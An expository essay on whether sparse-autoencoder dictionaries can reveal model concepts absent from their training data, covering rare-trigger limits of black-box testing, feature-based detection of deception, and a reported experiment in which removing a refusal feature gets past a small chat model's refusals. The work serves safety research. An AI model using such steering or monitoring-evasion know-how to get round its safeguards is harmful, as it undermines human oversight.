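# Do abstract features let interpretability see beyond the inputs it was trained on?

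## Feature dictionaries and what counts as an unseen input

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. In a large language model, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token of input (a word or a piece of one) and passes it to the next layer. Nobody can read the meaning of these vectors directly, so researchers break them down into features. A feature pairs a direction in the space of activations with a rule for when the feature fires. Researchers take each feature to stand for a concept the model may represent, such as a bridge, a bug in code or a refusal. The set of features for one layer is called a dictionary, and researchers learn it from a sample of inputs.

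One reason to look inside a model is to notice dangerous behaviour that tests of its outputs have missed. Critics object that a dictionary learned from a sample of inputs has the same blind spot as those tests. Defenders answer that features stand for general concepts, which also appear in languages, media and models absent from the sample and combine to describe new situations. Much of the disagreement depends on what "new" means, because an input can be new in several ways.

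### The limits of behavioural testing

Behavioural testing judges a model by its outputs on a chosen set of inputs. Its main limit is that a finite test can show that a system meets its specification only on the paths the test exercised. This limit is familiar from software engineering, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) restates it for AI. A language model can also give different outputs for the same input, so testing it involves sampling outputs as well as inputs. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), safety evaluations often try to cover many kinds of input but draw a single output from each.

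Suppose that a model misbehaves only when some trigger is present, that a random test input contains the trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, and that the testers try $m$ inputs. The chance that they never meet the trigger is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, or roughly $e^{-m\varepsilon}$. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger and the testers try 10,000 inputs, that chance is still 37 per cent. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows more generally that when $m\varepsilon$ is small, no evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk from a model whose trigger is rare in testing and common in use. This is a worst-case result and does not estimate how many real models have such triggers.

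*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that other industries typically require evidence that systems able to cause severe harm have failure probabilities of around $10^{-9}$, which no known method can provide through black-box testing alone. A tester would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to claim such a rate with 95 per cent confidence.

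Extrapolation can narrow the gap somewhat. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query produces a given bad behaviour, and found that the largest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries. This let them use small tests to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the query volume. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the early ones, while the worry about unseen inputs is mostly about inputs of a different kind. Behavioural tests also don't explain the failures they find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that defeats a safeguard, where the tester learns that the safeguard failed but not which components were responsible.

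### Learning a dictionary

Dictionary methods assume that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed with small artificial networks that a layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This arrangement, called superposition, works when each concept is rarely present, because few concepts then interfere with one another at the same time.

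If researchers could undo superposition and list every feature, they could make claims about all of a model's concepts at once. Elhage and colleagues saw this as a way to catch "unknown unknowns", problems nobody had thought to test for. This goal distinguishes a feature dictionary from a better test suite, and it is also the part of the approach most vulnerable to the objection about sampling.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer. The version below is the one that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation, a vector of $D$ numbers, rescaled so that its squared length averages $D$. The encoder computes a strength for each of $F$ features:

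$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} - t_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,F$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the encoder row of feature $i$, a list of $D$ learned weights, $t_i$ is a learned threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. Feature $i$ fires when its strength $a_i$ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

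The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant vector. Whatever the sum fails to rebuild, $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[\,\|\mathbf{r}\|^2 + \lambda\,(a_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + a_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|)\,\big]$$

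where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features in use, so that only a few of them fire on any one token, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The most important symbol here is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$, an average over the dictionary data, meaning the inputs whose activations the SAE saw in training. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) writes the same average for a slightly different SAE as $\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}$, a sum over a finite set $X$ of activations. An activation that resembles nothing in $X$ has no term in that sum, so training does not correct what the encoder does with it. Likewise, if a concept never occurs in $X$, giving it its own feature would not reduce the training error.

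The encoder can also fail on a new input even when the dictionary's directions are sound. Bricken and colleagues describe the encoder as a linear approximation to sparse coding, which runs a new search for the best few directions for each activation. They chose the approximation partly because it handles large datasets and partly because a stronger method might recover information that the model itself cannot access. In experiments on synthetic data, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found that feature strengths from a single linear pass were worse than those from a separate optimisation for each sample. So when a feature does not activate on an unfamiliar input, the dictionary may lack the right direction, or the encoder may miss a direction that the dictionary contains.

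### Three samples and four grades of novelty

Discussions of "unseen" inputs tend to conflate three samples: the text used to train the model, the activations used to train the dictionary, and the inputs used to label each feature. Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text corpus. To build the dictionary, they ran the finished model on 40 million passages from the same corpus, took 250 tokens from each, and trained the SAE on just over 8 billion of the resulting activations. The labeling sample is much smaller. A person or another model looks at some inputs on which a feature fires and writes a description. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with passages from the 20 texts that activate each one most strongly. To check a handful of labels, they had another model grade roughly 1,000 activations of each feature,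 drawn from the dictionary's own training data. A good grade is evidence that the label fits that data, but not that it fits inputs from elsewhere.

An input can be of a kind that is common in one sample but missing from another. Claude 3 Sonnet's developers had fine-tuned it on conversations in a "Human/Assistant" format, but the dictionary data contained none of them. *IRIS* (2026), a study of vision models, has a similar but smaller case. It builds each dictionary from 256 natural photographs, but the test images are gratings, the striped patterns that vision scientists use to measure sensitivity to orientation. Conversely, if researchers train a dictionary on documents written after the model's own training ended, those documents are new to the model but not to the dictionary. Texts may also be new only relative to a feature's label, if they are common in the dictionary data but activate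 the feature too weakly for anyone to have looked at them when writing the label.

The critics' objection is about the data used to train the feature dictionary, so "novel" here means novel relative to that data unless otherwise stated. There are four grades of novelty.

| Grade | What differs from the dictionary data | Example for a dictionary learned from English text |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | Another example of a familiar kind | A fresh news story about a bridge |
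| New surface form | A known concept in another language or medium | A Korean sentence about a bridge, or a photograph of one |
| New combination | Known concepts that have not occurred together before (a compositional shift) | A bridge in the comments of a payroll program |
| New concept | Something of which the data held no example | A type of structure invented after the data was collected |

Evidence has to be sorted by the grade of unseen input it covers, because success at one grade does not establish success at another. Good reconstruction on held-out text from the same corpus shows that a dictionary works on new instances. A feature learned from text that also fires on photographs is a much more impressive result, but the concept was already in the dictionary's training data, so the result does not show what happens with a concept that was missing from it.

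The boundary between a new combination and a new concept is less firm than the table suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that if two features always occur together in the activation data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The loss above can favor merging them into one feature. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular unit directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and the dictionary data contains them only together, at equal strength $s$, so that the activation is $s(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})$. Two separate features reconstruct it perfectly with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda s$. A single feature along $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ also reconstructs it perfectly, with a penalty of only $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda s$.

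When $\mathbf{u}$ occurs alone, the merged feature fires at half its former strength and half of the activation's squared length remains as reconstruction error, assuming the encoder row points along the merged direction and the thresholds are zero. An analyst who looked only at the features would see a weak instance of both concepts. The input is a new combination in terms of the model's concepts, but the dictionary has no separate entry for either concept.

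### A test of abstraction

Defenders of dictionaries often call features "abstract", a word that needs a testable definition. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) give one in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded neurons in monkeys that switched between two sets of rules without any signal of the change. To study how the neurons represented the current set, they fitted a linear classifier, which interpretability researchers call a probe, to tell the two sets apart under some task conditions, then tested it under conditions left out of the fitting. For example, they might fit it on trials that ended in a reward and test it on trials that did not. They called the resulting accuracy, averaged over the possible ways of dividing the conditions, cross-condition generalisation performance. A variable counts as abstract when this score is significantly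 better than it would be if each condition's activity sat at a random location.

Ordinary held-out testing is much weaker. It fits a probe on some trials from every condition and tests it on other trials from the same conditions, which corresponds to the new instances in the table.

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for "bridge" on English text and tries it on Korean. In this simplified example, an activation has three numbers. English text gives (0, 0, 0) without a bridge and (1, 0, 0) with one, and the probe checks whether the first number is above one half. If Korean text gives (0, 1, 0) without a bridge and (1, 1, 0) with one, the probe is right every time, because the bridge shifts the activation in the same direction in both languages.

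Suppose instead that Korean text about a bridge gives (0, 1, 1). The English rule now outputs "no bridge" for every Korean sentence, so it scores 50 per cent in a balanced test, which is chance. But a probe fitted on both languages together, with the rule "first number plus third number above one half", makes no mistakes. In this second case, the model has the information in both languages but no common format for it, and ordinary held-out testing would not distinguish this case from the first.

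In language models, abstraction is a matter of degree and varies from one variable to another within the same model. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had models play a text game with made-up words, in which a hidden context determined the right answers and switched without notice. In the base models, linear probes identified the current context with an accuracy of 0.750, but cross-condition accuracy was only 0.591, where guessing would give 0.5. Fine-tuning the models on the game raised these figures to 0.869 and 0.666. Probes could identify the made-up word with an accuracy of about 0.99, whether they were tested in the context they were fitted on or in a different one.

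To apply the test to a dictionary, a researcher can treat a feature's encoder row and threshold as a probe, keep them fixed, and count the bridges the probe misses and its false alarms in the condition left out. That condition must also be absent from the dictionary's training data. Large collections of "English" web text usually contain some Korean pages, so Korean text that appears to be a new surface form would be only a new instance. The test also needs the concept to be present in at least one of the fitting conditions, so it cannot measure performance on new concepts.

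Counting false alarms is essential because an encoder returns a number for any activation. The expression inside the ReLU is positive everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, including regions that contained none of the dictionary's training data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reports an example from a dictionary for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. One feature encoded islands and beaches on the web text used to train the SAE, but it fired inside nested indentation on computer code, where its original label would be misleading.

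## The case that abstract features reach beyond the sampled inputs

Templeton and colleagues make the defenders' case most directly, near the end of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They hope interpretability can serve as a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that appears safe in training will also be safe in use. They accept that this works only if the analysis holds off-distribution, on inputs unlike those used to train the dictionary. This requirement matters most if developers want to cite the analysis in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy.

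*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports two reasons for optimism that features generalize beyond the inputs used to find them. The dictionary was trained only on text, yet its features also fired on images. Features also often fired on both abstract discussion of a concept and concrete examples of it. For instance, a security vulnerability feature responded to prose about vulnerabilities and to code that contained them.

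Developers can't collect examples of every way a model might deceive someone, because some of those ways have not happened yet. But people have written about deception at great length. If a single feature activates on both discussions and acts of deception, a dictionary trained on the discussions could detect acts that nobody has recorded, because they would be new forms of a concept it had already learned. Templeton and colleagues hope that analysts will catch specific instances of safety concerns as long as the dictionary's training data include abstract discussion of those concerns.

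However, the more kinds of context a feature fires in, the less an analyst can conclude about the model's behavior from seeing the feature fire. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a model may use a feature related to harmful AI when it explains that it is trained to be harmless.

They also call their observations very preliminary and warn against inferring too much from them. They are not surprised that a model trained on varied text has features for betrayal, flattery and killer robots. They are more interested in when these features activate, for example during a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). They list two ways their method could mislead them, though they have seen no evidence of either. Grouping fine-grained concepts into features differently might change some results, and a feature's effects on later computation might not match what its activations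 suggest. They also think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. With their methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did.

Even an incomplete dictionary can contain concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already chosen. Templeton and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, which represented whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. Researchers had first assumed that it would represent each square as black or white, an assumption that dictionary learning would not have needed.

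### Reading the program instead of testing its inputs

The argument for looking inside models is older than sparse autoencoders. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, made it in *Interpretability* (2021), a call for research proposals written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He separated known safety problems, which developers can anticipate or easily observe, from unknown ones, which nobody thought to test for. Software engineers catch known problems by testing, but for unknown ones they rely on code review, careful engineering and sometimes formal verification, all of which require code that people can understand. If researchers could translate a network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, into algorithms that people understand, they could review networks the same way.

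A year later, Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) based the argument on the curse of dimensionality, which means that a space's volume grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible inputs of 100 tokens. Nobody can understand a function with that many possible inputs by going through them.

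Olah came to think that even the realistic ones among these inputs vary in far too many ways. For instance, an arbitrary object could enter any natural photograph from any side, and each possibility adds more dimensions. He says he was once quite invested in the objection that almost all of the inputs are gibberish, so analysts need to understand only the realistic ones.

People who reverse-engineer ordinary software face the same problem and solve it by reading the program. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, but anyone who reads its one line of code knows what it does with all of them, including pairs that nobody has ever added. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour, although the largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

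To read a program, one has to know what its variables stand for, since an instruction like $y = x + 5$ means little otherwise. Olah compares a network's parameters to a program's instructions and its activations to the program's memory. A reverse engineer divides memory into variables that people can understand separately, and interpretability researchers have to do the same with activations, where the variables would be features. Olah also concluded from the analogy that understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

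If the analogy holds, it offers a solution to the problem of rare triggers, because a rule such as "misbehave when this phrase appears" is in the parameters whether or not any test contains the phrase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the same reasoning to jailbreaks in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that people can currently discover a jailbreak only by finding one that works, whereas looking inside models might make it possible to block all of them systematically. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he went further and claimed that someone who sees how a model works can "in principle" deduce what it might do in a situation that nobody can test directly. He compared this to opening a watch that keeps good time and finding a worn part that will soon fail.

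Most of these texts come from Anthropic, but the view has supporters elsewhere. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) is a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team. It similarly argues that developers who know why an AI safety method works can better predict which changes would break it than developers who know only that it has worked so far.

The most ambitious goal is to rule out a behaviour altogether. Olah (2023) observed in *Interpretability Dreams* that people want claims such as "a model will never lie", which concern the worst case and unfamiliar inputs, while machine learning usually deals with averages over a distribution. Elhage and colleagues hoped for a complete list of features, which might give analysts something finite to check instead of individual inputs.

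Elhage and colleagues point out that any model that represents the world will have to represent bad behaviour too, so showing that a model has no feature for deception would not be enough. They suggest showing instead that none of the deception features takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out some computation. But one deception feature missing from the list of the model's features could make that claim false, and they acknowledge that in a model with superposition it is hard to know how many features the list should contain. Amodei put the number of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet at over 30 million and suggested that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found about 3 per cent at most. Olah called the whole idea vague and highly speculative.

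### Counting the combinations

A list of features can cover far more situations than it has entries, because features combine. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains this with coloured shapes. A network could represent every combination of ten colours and ten shapes with 100 neurons, one for each coloured shape, or with 20, one for each colour and one for each shape. In the network with 20 neurons, a purple triangle activates "purple" and "triangle" even if no purple triangle has appeared before. An analyst who knows what those two neurons represent can interpret the new combination without having seen it.

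The advantage grows quickly with the number of features. If a model has 1,000 features and exactly ten are active at once, the number of possible combinations is

$$\binom{1000}{10} = \frac{1000\times 999\times\dots\times 991}{10!} \approx 2.6\times 10^{23}$$

If testers ran a billion prompts and each produced a different combination of features, they would cover about one combination in 260 trillion. The analyst has only 1,000 features to learn. Adding a feature to the model gives the analyst one more to learn but creates about $2.7\times10^{21}$ new combinations.

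This comparison somewhat understates what testing can cover, because a behaviour may depend on only a few of the active features. If it depends on two, the tests only need to cover every pair. A set of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs, and each prompt with ten active features covers 45 of them. A billion varied prompts could cover every pair many times over.

But real dictionaries are much larger. Thirty million features form about $4.5\times10^{14}$ pairs, and with ten active at a time, a billion prompts could cover at most one pair in 10,000. So the counting argument works even for behaviour that depends on only two features. However, the analyst now has to deal with 30 million features instead of 1,000.

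Features also can't combine as freely as assumed in the count. Olah points out that composition and superposition use the same limited space, so more of one leaves less room for the other. A layer of $m$ on-or-off neurons has $2^m$ states, and $n$ on-or-off features that can occur in any combination need $2^n$ states, so the layer can represent at most $m$ such features. It can represent more only if many combinations are rare or never occur. Language models appear to rely heavily on superposition, so their features may interfere with one another when an input contains a very unusual combination of concepts. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. If an input did contain two such features, they would partly or wholly cancel.

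### The reply in five premises

These arguments form a single case with five premises, although none of the texts sets it out this way. Some uses don't need all five. An alarm for a danger people have already described, such as a feature that fires on vulnerable code, needs only premises 1 to 3. Predicting what a model will do in an untested situation needs all five, and ruling out a behaviour needs all five and a complete list of features.

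1. The model reuses concepts across contexts. It represents a bridge in the same way in a novel, an engineering manual and the comments of a payroll program. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect this. When a concept has its own direction, whatever later layers learn to do with that direction may carry over to contexts far from those in which they learned it. The right evidence is the cross-condition test of abstraction, because success in familiar contexts is not enough. Olah notes that a linear probe could detect "red" even in a network with a separate neuron for each coloured shape, although that network has no feature for red. The probe would simply learn to add up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, and it would miss any red shape left out of its fitting data.

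2. The dictionary recovers those concepts. The parameters are a complete description of the model whatever inputs researchers sample, but a dictionary learned from activations depends on the sample. This premise therefore has to connect Olah's argument about programs to the dictionaries that researchers actually use. The cleanest test uses a network whose concepts are known in advance, such as a small artificial one, and checks whether the dictionary finds them. Language models come with no such answer key, and Templeton and colleagues concede that reconstruction and sparsity are only proxies for what they want. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes a more demanding check. Researchers explain when each feature fires, simulate the activations from the explanations alone, put the simulated activations into the model and see whether it performs as well as before. According to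 the essay, the strongest metrics its author and colleagues can devise give every existing interpretability technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones.

3. Each feature keeps its meaning in new contexts. The same test works here with the feature in place of the probe, provided that its label is also fixed in advance and that the people who judge whether the concept is present don't know whether the feature fired. The transfer to images and the vulnerability feature's response to real code are evidence that features fire on some inputs where they should. They don't establish how often features fire where they shouldn't.

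4. People can read a combination from its parts. Elhage and colleagues call the underlying property decomposability, which means that what a feature stands for doesn't depend on the values of other features. They consider it the most important of the properties they list, because without it an analyst who had learned all 1,000 features separately would still have to study their combinations. A suitable test would use combinations missing from the dictionary data. Analysts would describe each input from its active features alone, and researchers would compare the descriptions with the inputs. The test should include relations between concepts, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same ones, and *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that a search for meaningful vectors may miss relational information.

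5. Analysts can work out what the features do to behaviour. It is one thing to know that a deception feature is active and another to know what the model will output. Steering experiments provide some evidence, because they show whether raising or lowering a feature changes the output as expected. For a whole circuit, researchers can disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. The most direct evidence would be a prediction that analysts make from the features before anyone runs the model on the new kind of input. Olah described a still higher standard, a "proof by induction" in which analysts take their account of one layer as given and show that the weights produce the features they have described in the next. An analyst who could do this for every layer could trace the computation from input to output. When he wrote this in 2021, nobody fully understood any non-trivial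 network. A reader who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone could meet such a standard, because a fully reliable answer about a model requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in it would make the answer wrong. The commenter thought that even approximate answers were hard to get in practice, partly because of self-repair, in which some parts of a network compensate when researchers disable others.

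## The case that a dictionary stays tied to its sample

Critics mainly dispute the second premise of the defenders' case, that the dictionary recovers the concepts the model uses. A model may represent a concept with the same direction in every context, while the dictionary has no entry for it. The dictionary is trained separately, on a sample of activations, and nothing in that training transfers the model's abstraction to it.

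### A concept with no entry

Take a layer whose activations have three numbers and a dictionary with two features. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0, 0) and the label "bridge". Feature 2 has the direction (0, 1, 0) and the label "payroll". Each encoder row equals the feature's direction, and the thresholds and the constant vector are zero. Now the model meets the new type of structure from the table of novelty grades, which it represents along (0.6, 0, 0.8). Nothing of the kind occurred in the dictionary data. The dictionary computes

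$$a_1 = 0.6,\qquad a_2 = 0,\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = (0.6,\,0,\,0),\qquad \mathbf{r} = (0,\,0,\,0.8)$$

An analyst who looks at the features would wrongly read the activation as a moderately strong bridge. The activation has a squared length of 1 and the error 0.64, so the reconstruction misses 64 per cent of the activation. With a threshold above 0.6, feature 1 would not activate and all of the activation would be error.

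More training on the same data would not help. Each time the new concept occurs, the two existing features cost $0.64 + 0.6\lambda$ in the loss, and a feature of its own would cost $\lambda$. If the concept makes up a fraction $p$ of the dictionary data, a new entry therefore lowers the average loss by

$$p\,(0.64 - 0.4\lambda)$$

A dictionary gains nothing in training from representing a concept that is absent from its sample, and little from representing a rare one, however important either is to the model. Because the dictionary has a fixed number of entries, training tends to use them for more common concepts, so it may miss rare concepts as well as absent ones.

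O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite an example from the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the boroughs of London and dozens of streets, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

### Reconstruction error as an alarm

Defenders can reply that what the dictionary misses at least shows up as reconstruction error, which analysts can measure on any input without knowing which concept caused it. In the example, the error is zero for a familiar bridge and 64 per cent for the new structure, so a simple threshold would catch the new structure.

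The example makes reconstruction error look like a more reliable warning than it is. If the new concept were at (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead, the dictionary would rebuild it with zero error but falsely report a bridge at 0.6 and payroll at 0.8. Real dictionaries usually have many more directions than the activation has dimensions, which gives a new concept more chances to lie close to some combination of old ones. Real activations also carry many concepts at once, so the error from one new concept can be small. If the new concept contributes 5 per cent of an activation's squared length, and the dictionary misses 64 per cent of that contribution but rebuilds everything else, the error is only 3.2 per cent of the squared length.

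An error that small would be hard to notice, because dictionaries leave a good deal of error on familiar text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

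Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this everyday error in published dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They ran 300 passages of the Pile through the models and fitted linear regressions that predicted the error from the original activation. On held-out activations, the regressions explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length and 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector itself. Noise unrelated to the activation would have given figures near zero. Large dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear regressions could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed.

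Engels and colleagues kept the directions but replaced the encoder with a stronger search. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 per cent, and the unpredictable part hardly changed, so a weak encoder was not the main cause of the error.

A fixed threshold on reconstruction error would therefore flag familiar tokens that dictionaries always reconstruct badly. Since the size of the error is so predictable, analysts could try flagging only error that exceeds its predicted size. It is still unclear whether this would catch a new concept, because all the text in these experiments came from the Pile, and a regression fitted to familiar activations may be inaccurate on unfamiliar ones.

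Chen, Kur and colleagues come closer to a direct test in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026). They trained dictionaries on safe text only, then tried to detect unsafe text (harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks) by its reconstruction error. For each model, they sorted about 206,000 safe examples into clusters with similar features and adjusted the dictionary slightly for each cluster. They scored each new example by its reconstruction error under the dictionary for its nearest cluster.

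Across five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the dictionary-based score was higher for an unsafe example than for a safe one 91 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is a real signal from material the dictionary had not seen, but it is weaker as a working alarm. With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of safe examples raised a false alarm, it caught between 45 and 72 per cent of the unsafe ones, depending on the model, while a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught more than 90 per cent. The dictionary was also not essential, since a standard statistical model of the raw activations scored unsafe examples above safe ones 90 per cent of the time without it.

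Harmless text can also be unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues warn of this and measured its effect on a related score, which compares an example's feature strengths with those typical of its cluster instead of using the error. When they added two kinds of harmless text missing from the training data, this score did worse than guessing on three of six models because it ranked the added text as more suspicious than the unsafe examples. Calibration on 1 per cent of the unsafe data and 1 per cent of the unfamiliar harmless data brought both scores to 96 per cent or more. But this calibration requires unsafe examples, which the alarm was meant to do without.

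*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also uses features instead of error, in an image classifier. The method flags an image whose feature strengths differ too much from the average for its predicted class. A similar check might catch the concept at (0.6, 0.8, 0), since "bridge" and "payroll" rarely fire together. It would also flag a real mention of a bridge in the comments of a payroll program, even though the dictionary describes that input correctly.

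Even when an alarm is right, analysts can't tell from it what they are looking at. Some researchers add the dictionary's error to their circuit diagrams as an extra node so the diagram accounts for the whole activation. Sharkey and colleagues consider this inadequate because that node contains everything the dictionary failed to explain.

### The refusal experiment

The best-controlled evidence that a dictionary's training data matters comes from a 2024 experiment on refusals, which Sharkey and colleagues cite. The experimenters trained two SAEs on the same middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. One learned from the Pile and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots. The experimenters wrapped the Pile passages in the model's chat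 format so that the two datasets would differ in content but not in layout.

They then needed a concept that the model was known to represent, so they computed the refusal direction, which is the average activation at the last token of harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier work had shown that removing this direction from a model's activations suppresses refusals.

The experimenters first compared how well each dictionary could rebuild this direction. They passed the harmful and harmless activations through each dictionary and computed the same difference from the reconstructions. The chat dictionary's version was much closer to the original. The gap widened when they limited the number of features. It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary.

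The two dictionaries' features also seemed to represent different things. The chat dictionary's most important features for the task fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, or at the end of harmless ones. Among the Pile dictionary's top three, one often fired at the end of the assistant's replies and another on line breaks in text about chemistry. The Pile feature closest to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the experimenters interpreted it as a general feature for references to harm.

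The steering test took the feature from each dictionary that best matched the refusal direction and removed that feature's direction from every layer and token while the model answered 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat feature got past refusals more often than removing the Pile feature, and slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself.

The Pile dictionary had no good entry for one of the most safety-relevant concepts in the model, but this would have been hard to detect from general quality scores. On chat data, it explained 75 per cent of the variance in the activations, against 81 per cent for the chat dictionary. An analyst who saw only those two numbers would probably conclude that the Pile dictionary was slightly worse overall.

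The Pile contains plenty of writing about harm, and the dictionary learned a feature from it. But that feature only roughly matched the concept the model used when it refused, much as "bridge" only roughly matched the new structure. This casts some doubt on the hope that a dictionary can learn to recognise a real danger from abstract discussion of it.

However, the experiment covers only one tiny model, one concept and one dictionary per dataset, with no repeats to show how much the results vary by chance. The concept is also rare in the training data, not strictly absent from it. The experimenters suspected that harmful instructions were too uncommon in the Pile to get one of the dictionary's 32,768 entries, and that a much larger dictionary might have included the feature, but they did not test this.

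Later work has supported the main finding. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries trained on broad text. The medical dictionaries explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance, and linear regression could predict less of their error, which suggests that they picked up directions the broad ones missed. The medical dictionaries had features for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while several of the Gemma Scope features listed in the comparison fired on words such as "often" and "get". The two sets came from different teams, so this comparison isolates the effect of the data less cleanly than the refusal experiment.

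O'Neill and colleagues conclude that researchers should train dictionaries for particular domains. This is sensible advice for medicine, where the domain is known in advance, but it offers little help with unforeseen dangers, because researchers wouldn't know which data to collect.

Sharkey and colleagues call dependence on the dataset an undesirable property in a method that people had hoped would find the fundamental units of a network's computation. They also allow for other explanations when a dictionary lacks a concept the analyst is looking for. The dictionary may be too small, or the model may not divide up the world as the analyst expects, in which case the dictionary is working as intended.

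### The same data, different features

Even a perfect sample would not determine what the dictionary contains, because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the random seed that sets those weights, keeping the model, the data and the order of the data the same. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if both methods chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

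Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. Smaller dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. The ReLU SAEs described earlier were also more stable than TopK SAEs, a newer kind that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

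Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only that description could predict quite accurately where it fired. The nearest feature in the other dictionary was unrelated, so an analyst with only that dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that such a feature could exist.

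More data may not fix this. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to yield roughly the same dictionary and feature strengths, apart from the order and sign of the entries. Older dictionary-learning algorithms often have this guarantee, but ordinary SAEs do not.

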